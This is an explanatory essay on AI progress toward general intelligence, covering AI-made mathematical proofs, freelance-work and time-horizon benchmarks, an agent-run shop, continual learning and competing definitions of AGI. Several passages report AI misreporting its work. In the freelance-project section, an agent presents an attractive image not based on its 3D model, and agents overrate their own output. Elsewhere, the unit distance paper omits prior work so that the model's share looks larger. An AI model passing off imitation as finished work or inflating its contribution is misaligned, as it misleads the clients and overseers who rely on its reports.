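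Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, suggested making this disagreement more precise by measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints amount to k yes-or-no choices, an expert without them would have to try up to 2^k combinations, or about a million when k is 20. For the unit distance proof, the hints might begin with "look for a counterexample", then "take the best known construction and generalize it", then "let f grow". Gowers guessed that the full list was fairly short, even allowing for how surprising the first hint would have been. He thought that an earlier proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, which solved a related Erdős problem, would have needed many more hints. In May he nevertheless expected that AI would soon produce results that nobody could explain away as easier than they had looked.

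The Riemann proof seems to fit that forecast. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a number theorist who thought the argument drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof is also evidence against the suspicion that machines solve famous problems that happen to suit them. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that people had named this problem in advance, more than any other, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI.

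In Gowers's terms, however, Alpöge spent months supplying hints. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argued that current AI couldn't have done it alone, and that AGI wouldn't have needed a mathematician to guide it. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Persiflage, leaves open how much of Alpöge's success came from skill with AI and how much from access to better models and more computing power. Neither the unit distance proof nor the Riemann proof is a clear case of a machine reaching a very deep argument alone. A machine worked alone on the unit distance proof, but that argument may have needed few hints, and Claude had an expert's help with the much deeper Riemann proof. Marcus therefore describes the collaboration fairly, but needing help doesn't make Claude's share imitation, any more than having a co-author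 makes a mathematician an imitator.

### Search and easy checking

A critic might say that the machine just tried things until something worked, and some AI mathematics does resemble that. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve, a system that researchers tried on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution for 23 and matched it for 36. One of the researchers thought an expert might have obtained any single result in a few months.

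Blind search can't explain how the Jacobian counterexample was found. Each of its three formulas could contain up to 120 terms, and Tao counted 1,299 conditions they would have to meet for the determinant to be constant. Even if each term's coefficient could be only −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try. Claude, Alpöge or both must have narrowed the choice enormously by sensing which structures were promising.

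Shankar examined the model's written reasoning for the unit distance proof and found that the model went quickly through a vast range of ideas, mostly attempts to build a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. Written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model gets its answer, but this one ends in a valid proof, so at least the steps that make up the proof contributed to the result. Tsimerman thought AI's advantage was partly stamina, since a model can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without becoming overwhelmed. Mathematicians' careers are too short for them to spend much time on ideas that will probably fail.

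Easy checking in mathematics helps with reward training and lets a model that works with a proof checker discard its mistakes before anyone sees them. Success in mathematics may therefore not carry over to history or medicine, where answers are harder to check. But easy checking doesn't make the mathematics any less new, because a checker only rejects bad proofs, and someone or something still has to produce the good one.

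### Who did the groundwork?

In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts, including Douglas and Gross, accepted the proof in November, but they said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which it rests.

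The unit distance paper also left out closely related work. Wood noted that if a human author had done this, readers would assume that the author didn't know of the work and had found the ideas independently. Readers can't assume this of a model trained on a large part of the literature. The missing references deprive people of credit and make the model's contribution look larger than it was. The contribution looks smaller once the references are added, but Alon and colleagues, who supplied many of them, still identified letting f grow as a novel ingredient of the argument.

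### An enzyme outside mathematics

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CRISPR is a defence that bacteria use against viruses, and biologists have adapted it to edit genes. Together the agents worked for about 20,000 hours, as many as a person with normal working hours works in ten years.

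CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* in September that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

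If Anthropic is right about its data, two groups may have found the same thing independently, as Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace did with natural selection. The overlap would then count in the agents' favour, because specialists had also considered the system worth studying. If people told the agents where to look and what to look for, the agents contributed mostly labour. The finding alone can't settle which of these happened, but a full record of the agents' instructions would help.

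The case also shows how much mathematics benefits from having results that are easy to check. Researchers can confirm that a stretch of DNA exists, but they need laboratory work to find out what it does. In early October nobody knew what this system did, so it is at most an unexplained discovery.

### Would human discoveries pass?

Most of these objections would also rule out discoveries made by people. In 1908 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré described mathematical invention as choosing the few useful combinations among the many useless ones. Paul Ehrlich's laboratory found the first effective drug for syphilis by testing hundreds of compounds. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture with a method that Richard Hamilton had developed, then turned down a million-dollar prize partly because he considered Hamilton's contribution no smaller than his own. According to an article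 from the Mathematical Association of America, the unit distance proof used ideas mathematicians had already explored, but a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity.

Deutsch's criterion is stricter because it requires explanations. Bloom asked whether the unit distance proof had taught mathematicians something about the problem, and his answer was a "moderated yes". The proof revealed that deep number theory matters for such questions in geometry, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. That seems enough to refute the claim that no program has produced a new explanation, at least if an explanation can be mathematical. The Jacobian counterexample meets the criterion less well. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complained in *Jacobian Conjecture* that it arrived without any explanation, and they tried to supply part of one. Tao also gave his own account,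 using a chatbot to discuss the problem and check calculations. None of the three proofs explains anything in nature, which Deutsch's dark matter example would require.

Besides settling questions, mathematicians build theories, formulate definitions and ask interesting questions. Gowers listed these as separate activities and guessed that AI would soon reach a high level at them too. But in each of the three mathematical results described here, the machine worked on a question that a person had asked decades earlier.

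## Where do current systems still fall short of people?

In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest public model did acceptable work on fewer than half of the freelance jobs in a standard test. A shortfall like this can have at least three causes. The model may be unreliable, able to do the work but often making mistakes. It may lack something the work requires, such as a way to retain what it learned last week. Or it may only imitate the work, producing something that looks finished but doesn't do the job. Repeating a task can help separate these causes, because an unreliable model sometimes succeeds, while a model that lacks something necessary keeps failing.

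### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 240 real projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the website Upwork. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and a professional's finished work. The subjects include architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

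An agent gets the brief and the files. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the job they ordered. Work that matches the professional's counts as a success. Mazeika and colleagues found that checklists were often not enough, because a design could meet every item and still fall below professional standards. The judges therefore assess the work as a whole.

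In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about 6 of the 240. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November, or about 99 projects, compared with 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Better software and more time account for some of the rise. For the July tests, the Center gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent to criticise the work as a demanding client would, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The index is also easier than a freelancer's job in one respect, since it leaves out projects that require dealing with other people.

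In one failed project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on the 3D model. That was plainly imitation, but other failures looked more like a beginner's work, such as an engagement ring by Fable 5 with clumsy prongs holding the stone.

Agents are also poor at catching such faults. The Center built an automated judge tuned to match people's verdicts on older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. To notice the false bathroom picture, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and operating professional software is one of the things agents do worst. Human judges do open the files, so it is hard to explain 99 accepted projects as surface imitation.

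### Longer tasks and higher reliability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It gives an agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time. The *50% time horizon* is the length of task at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this is not how long an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. The curve amounts to this formula, where k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

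odds of success = (50% horizon / task length)^k

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it succeeded half the time on tasks that take people that long, but its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. If the odds of success fall as a power of task length, these figures imply an exponent k of about 0.81 and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

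Unreliability explains only part of this drop. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help with the mixed tasks but not with those it always failed.

Newer models have much longer horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. METR warned at the time that its tests could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. After METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more.

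METR added longer tasks in November, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon, the length of the tasks models can finish, doubles about every 3.6 months. If requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% shortens Astra's horizon by the same proportion as GPT-5's, it would fall from 40 hours to about 7.

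Those numbers are rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time hardly changes under different assumptions, but that errors in the human completion times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

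AI agents do less well on everyday work than tests suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data on the tasks that employees at OpenAI and Google give their own agents. The agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates from METR's tests were 33 and 41 times as long. However, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Agents can therefore do a lot of long work, but not reliably.

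An 80% standard is also severe if some of the tasks people assign are ones nobody could complete. If 15% of the tasks were impossible as described, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, it could not reach 80% at any task length.

Outside software, the time a task takes a person may be the wrong measure of how hard it is for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

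Work that depends on judgement is another weak point. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At the research group Epoch AI, Hong tried six models on the group's own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

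Reward training works best when a program can check the answer. Models have had less of it in areas where this is difficult, so their weak judgement there is to be expected and doesn't show that they lack the capacity for judgement. METR's staff rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, a year after rating every model clearly below it. But there are only a few such tasks, so it is hard to tell how fast models are improving.

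### A shop run by an agent

Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run real businesses, started with a vending machine in Anthropic's office (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco to see how an agent would handle full responsibility for a business (Retail Customer Experience, *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco*, 2026). The agent, Luna, chooses the stock, sets prices and manages human employees.

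*On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's voice 13 days after the start, lists growing revenue, deals with local artists and a new book club. An early press report put total revenue at only $2,000, and the shop has a three-year lease to pay for. Claw Times reported that Luna got the staff schedule wrong the day after the grand opening and had to email employees to ask whether anyone could come in.

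Axel Backlund, one of the company's founders, said that Luna could do a shopkeeper's individual tasks but might lack something strategic that a profitable shop needs. He may be right, but one shop isn't enough evidence to confirm it. Many new shops lose money, and no human manager ran the same shop for comparison.

Some mistakes are more clearly due to unreliability. At a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove, according to a report that Willison (2026) quotes. When the staff objected, it suggested using an oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Any current language model can explain how to cook an egg, so Mona, unlike MYCIN, almost certainly had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it.

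### Learning that lasts

A human café manager who made Mona's mistake would probably never repeat it. A model's weights don't change while it works, so Mona can learn from the mistake only if its software saves a note about it.

Developers keep the weights fixed partly because new training can destroy old knowledge. Suppose a tiny network multiplies each of two inputs by a weight of 1 and adds the results. It correctly gives 2 for the inputs 1 and 1. It then has to learn that the inputs 1 and 0 should give 0. Training lowers the first weight to 0 and leaves the second alone, because a weight multiplied by 0 doesn't affect the answer. The new answer is right, but the old inputs now give 1 instead of 2. Weights of 0 and 2 would have fit both examples, but training on the new example alone doesn't find them.

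A neural network can lose what it has learned when it is trained on something new, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 with a network that learned to add 1 to other numbers, then lost the skill while learning to add 2. Developers can avoid the problem by mixing old examples with new ones, but that is too expensive to do after every conversation. They also have reason to be cautious about updating a model so often because many customers share the same weights, so one customer's secrets or errors could affect everyone, and because developers can't rely much on safety tests they ran before the model changed.

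Notes and long inputs make up for much of this. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 accepts up to a million tokens of input, which is roughly 750,000 words. That is enough for the history of a large project, including its past mistakes. But someone or something has to decide what to write down, and the model has to reread those notes each time.

Skills are harder to record in notes than facts are. In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner described a patient who could form almost no new conscious memories, yet got better from day to day at tracing a star seen only in a mirror. A model with notes has nearly the opposite problem. It can read a complete record of yesterday's practice, but the practice has not changed it. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee without any background could do in two hours. After a few months an employee is no longer new to the work, but a model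 still is, apart from what it can read in its notes.

Researchers have made progress on changing a model's weights without erasing what it already knows. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues added a large store of memory slots to a model and updated only the slots most specific to the new facts. Its score on older questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when ordinary training changed all the weights. In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues showed a model an expert's example, had it answer with the example in view, and trained the same model to answer that way without the example. The model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. Neither experiment came close to reproducing years in a job, which would include thousands of small lessons and some bad advice.

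The ability to retain what they learn is therefore the clearest example of something current systems lack. This gap is little evidence that they only imitate intelligence, since a doctor who lost the ability to form new memories would still understand medicine.

### How much text it takes

A child hears at most about 100 million words by early adolescence. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or about 270,000 times as many as the child hears.

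Comparing how much language a model and a child learn from is partly unfair, because the model learns much more than a child's vocabulary, including law, chemistry and dozens of languages. In the BabyLM contest, researchers trained models on at most 100 million words, and the best did about as well on tests of English grammar as Llama 2, which had trained on 2 trillion tokens. Most of the extra text may therefore teach knowledge of the world rather than grammar.

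Children also see and touch things. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than a language model gets from text. But children who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason well, so the amount of visual data can't explain the difference.

Another reply is that evolution did much of the learning before the child was born. This must be partly true, since a chimpanzee that grows up in a human home doesn't learn to talk. But the human genome has about 3.2 billion letters of two bits each, or 0.8 gigabytes, while a model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes. The genome is far too small to hold what a model learns from its text, and most of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. Evolution could have supplied a very good way of learning and some useful expectations about objects and people,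 so its role is closer to that of the researchers who design a network than to that of the training text.

People seem to have a better way of learning than current systems do. Once trained, a model can still pick up some things quickly. In the ARC-AGI games, for example, Astra needed fewer actions than most people. Models' need for data matters most on subjects with little text, such as a rare disease or the habits of a particular firm.

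### Robots and driverless cars

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play board games as well as adults but could not see and move as well as one-year-olds. He attributed this difference, now called *Moravec's paradox*, to evolution. Perception and movement have been evolving in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and people are not very good at it. Tasks that feel easy to a person may therefore be very complicated.

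A simpler explanation today for part of the paradox is that the Web contains trillions of words and almost no records of how hard fingers press on a wet glass. If data were the main obstacle, robots should improve as developers collect more. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though they often made mistakes. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, up from 27.6% for the previous version, but the test uses simulated robots, and a simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong in a real kitchen.

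Some of the difficulty has nothing to do with intelligence. In October 2025 the company 1X started taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household robot. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried it, an employee was controlling it remotely, and the robot took five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. Because a person was in control, the slowness must have come from the robot's hands, its sensors or the remote controls.

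Driverless cars have done far better. By January 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Researchers at the company found that they had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injuries, compared with human driving in the same cities. Driving suits machines better than housework does, because a car has few controls and its main aim is to avoid touching anything. Waymo also makes the task easier by preparing detailed maps of the areas it serves, much as McCarthy said a clear runway made automatic landing easy.

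Unusual events still cause trouble for self-driving cars. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions. The company explained that its cars could treat a dark light as a stop sign but sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and too many did so at once. These cars mostly need to become more reliable in rare situations, whereas home robots still lack good hands and enough experience.

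### Expert forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, in April and May 2026 and published the results in June. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour, which leaves out physical work such as housework.

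The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert put the chance of it happening at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60% by those years. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

Forecasters have often underestimated progress on tests. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in time (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March it was about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative.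 The 2026 panel expected the best 80% horizon to reach 3 to 4 hours by December, and Mythos Preview passed 3 hours before the survey closed.

These errors don't show that the 2050 date is too late. The panel's AGI would have to do nearly all the work of nearly every office profession, and Naam's figures suggest that test results can be far better than results at work. But the panel answered before the Remote Labor Index, which does measure paid work, rose to 41.3%.

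It is also unclear how to measure the remaining gap. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale for AI exists on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree on a thermometer is the same change in temperature. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects may have been harder or easier than the rise from 41.3% to 80% will be, and we can't tell which from the percentages.

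## What evidence would show that a machine has general intelligence?

In February 2026 Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that there was already enough evidence. In September, leaders of OpenAI and Nvidia said that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. Most sceptics who answered them accepted Astra's test results but doubted that such results could show general intelligence.

### The argument in *Nature*

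Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. They require breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance in each. They argue by *inference to the best explanation*, which means accepting the hypothesis that, if true, would best explain the evidence. We can't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand, so we infer it from how they talk and solve problems. Chen and his colleagues think we should make the same inference about a machine that behaves the same way.

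According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier is gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judged that leading models had already reached the expert tier. They don't require the superhuman tier for general intelligence, because hardly any person reaches it.

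They also answer ten objections. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of these answers and includes comments from philosophers who thought some were too quick.

One objection is that language models don't form goals of their own. Chen and colleagues reply that an Oracle of Delphi that answered correctly, but only when asked, would still be intelligent. Will Conner objects that general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly. The oracle example is a good answer to the claim that all intelligence needs goals, but it is weaker under their article's own definition, because noticing that something needs doing is a cognitive task that people do all day.

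Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models have no bodies by arguing that Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't diminish his intelligence, and that people would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues had defined general intelligence by what humans can do, then inconsistently called it an anthropocentric bias to include tasks that need a body. They could fix this by limiting the definition to non-physical tasks from the start.

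Models also need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues compare two chess masters, one of whom took ten years to reach a level that the other reached in one. They play equally well, but the faster learner is more intelligent if intelligence is efficiency in learning, as Chollet defines it.

One reply to the objection that models invent facts is that people also have false memories and often assert them confidently. A commenter responded that a philosophy professor can say roughly which of her answers are likely to be wrong, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. Testers can check this by asking people and models how confident they are in each answer. If they judge their own reliability well, about 90% of the answers they give with 90% confidence should be right.

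### Replies to the argument

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, accepted that we infer intelligence from behaviour but said that the inference must use everything we know. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance would no longer be enough if she learned that many people were making convincing artificial fruit. Similarly, Maudlin thinks that knowing engineers built a computer to produce output that seems intelligent gives us a reason to doubt that intelligence explains it.

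He is right that a machine's origin is relevant evidence and that using it is not a bias. But just as the shopper can also cut the apple open, researchers can look inside a model, and some have found that a model keeps track of a game board or chooses a rhyme in advance. An argument that uses all the available evidence has to include those findings.

Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro objected that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including ones they had never seen, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. In a more recent study, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. When there was little evidence, people became less confident or withheld judgement, while the models stayed confident.

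A different process is not necessarily a worse one, but a judge who ignores uncertainty will make avoidable mistakes, so the news study is stronger evidence than the pigeons. A better behavioural test could detect those mistakes.

Vannacci said that AGI would be established by evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour. No machine could meet this standard if it is taken literally, because a computer's program, data and hardware account for everything it does. The standard makes more sense if "mechanism" means something narrower, such as repeating common patterns from the training text. In that case, a machine that produced a proof found in no text would count against Vannacci.

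Developers also train models to produce the signs of intelligence that the tests look for. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) calls using the same tests to build and evaluate a system circular. This is a serious problem for tests of conversation, where the result is the judge's impression. It matters less when the result doesn't depend on an impression. Salvaggio grants, for example, that code either runs or doesn't.

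Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, denies that the dispute is about the best explanation. Nobody needs evidence to conclude that the stage magicians Penn and Teller only simulate magic, because their methods are ordinary tricks. Likewise, Feser thinks we know that computers only simulate intelligence because, as Searle argued, they respond only to the form of symbols. On his view, better training can produce only a more convincing simulation.

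The comparison assumes that we know which methods could produce a grasp of meaning, just as we know that sleight of hand isn't magic. Nerve cells, like machines, respond to physical signals rather than meanings. Feser can accept that because he believes that the human intellect is not material. His view is consistent, but nothing a machine did could be evidence for or against it.

### Standards with different verdicts

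In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the *Levels of AGI*, which rate how well a system performs separately from how broad it is. There are five levels above "No AI". An "emerging" system equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person, and a "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult. "Expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI. But Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* notes that they did not specify which tasks to use, how many make a system general, or how to measure the human level. Two examiners could therefore rate the same model differently.

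Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, are much more specific. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they adapt tests psychologists use on people, following a theory that divides human cognition into broad abilities. Each of ten abilities counts for 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The score excludes physical skills and specialised job knowledge.

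| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total doesn't show how uneven these abilities are. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an extreme weakness in one ability usually impairs a person's overall functioning, and that a score for machines should reflect this. One way is to use the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. With this method, GPT-5's zero for storing memories would make its overall score zero. A single point there would have raised the ordinary total from 57 to 58 and the geometric mean from 0 to about 49.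 The geometric mean therefore seems too sensitive to a trivial improvement, although the ordinary total seems to penalize a missing ability too little.

In August 2026 the project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still gave scores for only these two models. Newer models would probably do much better at reasoning about new problems. Their score for storing memories would depend on whether examiners counted notes saved by the software as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to avoid tasks that a system can solve by compensating for a missing ability, and rereading notes may be that kind of compensation.

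OpenAI's charter defines AGI by an economic standard, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, says that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A machine could therefore start or stop counting as AGI because the labour market changed. The standard is still useful for predicting effects on employment, and it is harder to satisfy with a good exam result.

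The definition also affects a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. Béchard reports that under the October 2025 agreement, a panel of experts must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI.

In a bet about the end of 2027, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, listed ten tasks and set the pass mark at eight. Seven are things that capable people or professionals do:

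- follow the plot of a new film
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn a new video game within hours
- write a persuasive legal brief without made-up cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human involvement. Passing requires eight of the ten tasks, so a machine that did all seven of the more ordinary ones would still need one of these. Hardly any person could do eight, so a pass would be very strong evidence of general intelligence, but a failure would be weak evidence against it.

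### Is there one thing to measure?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Many psychologists attribute this to a general factor, known as *g*. But Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She thinks different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. For example, young children's changeable minds help them learn quickly but make them poor at long-term planning.

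A general factor can appear in test scores without any single cause, as the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916. Suppose the mind had 100 unrelated small abilities and each test drew on 50 of them at random. Two tests would share about 25, which would give their scores a correlation of 25/50, or 0.5. Anyone analysing the scores would find a general factor, although the mind had no general ability. Likewise, the single number that Ho and colleagues used to explain most of the differences between AI models may not reflect a single underlying ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without consulting the research on human testing.

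*Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply to the *Nature* article, describes human-level intelligence as a mix of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense but not another. The reply doubts the question more than the article's argument. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that people differ too much to provide a fixed standard, and that even a typical person is good mainly at the tasks of a particular environment and culture.

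Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid comparison with people altogether. In 2007 they defined intelligence as a weighted total of an agent's performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × average reward

K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts for 1/1,024 as much as one that takes 10, so simple environments dominate the total. Nobody can calculate the total exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Chollet's measure exactly.

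Chen and colleagues say it is coherent to deny that general intelligence exists, but they set this view aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. That is reasonable if they want to compare machines with people by a familiar standard. But if Gopnik is right, machines will keep gaining abilities without there being a moment when AGI arrives. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing test* describes a proposal along these lines, to judge whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role instead of ranking all systems on one scale.

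### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at Astra's launch that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." In an interview, he said he personally thought "we're there". Days later, Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived. AGI Society found that neither had specified a definition, test or threshold, so it compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed.

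Astra scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on tasks that require operating a computer, and, with tools, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. For two of the older proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to produce something that its designers can't account for. OpenAI had also just disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The Society pointed out that abilities spread over several systems don't all belong to Astra.

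| Standard | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Expert tier in the *Nature* article | Passes, since weaker models already had |
| Levels of AGI | At least "emerging"; a higher level depends on the choice of tasks |
| Ten human abilities | No published score |
| OpenAI's charter | Falls short, if its 20.8% on freelance projects is typical of paid work |
| Eight of ten tasks | Not shown, since it needs at least one prize-level work |

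The sceptics gave different reasons. Within hours Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Rebecca Johnson said that no definition was stable enough to support a verdict. Her argument ruled out a verdict against Astra as well as Brockman's verdict in its favour, and she said only that the public evidence didn't establish that Astra had general intelligence.

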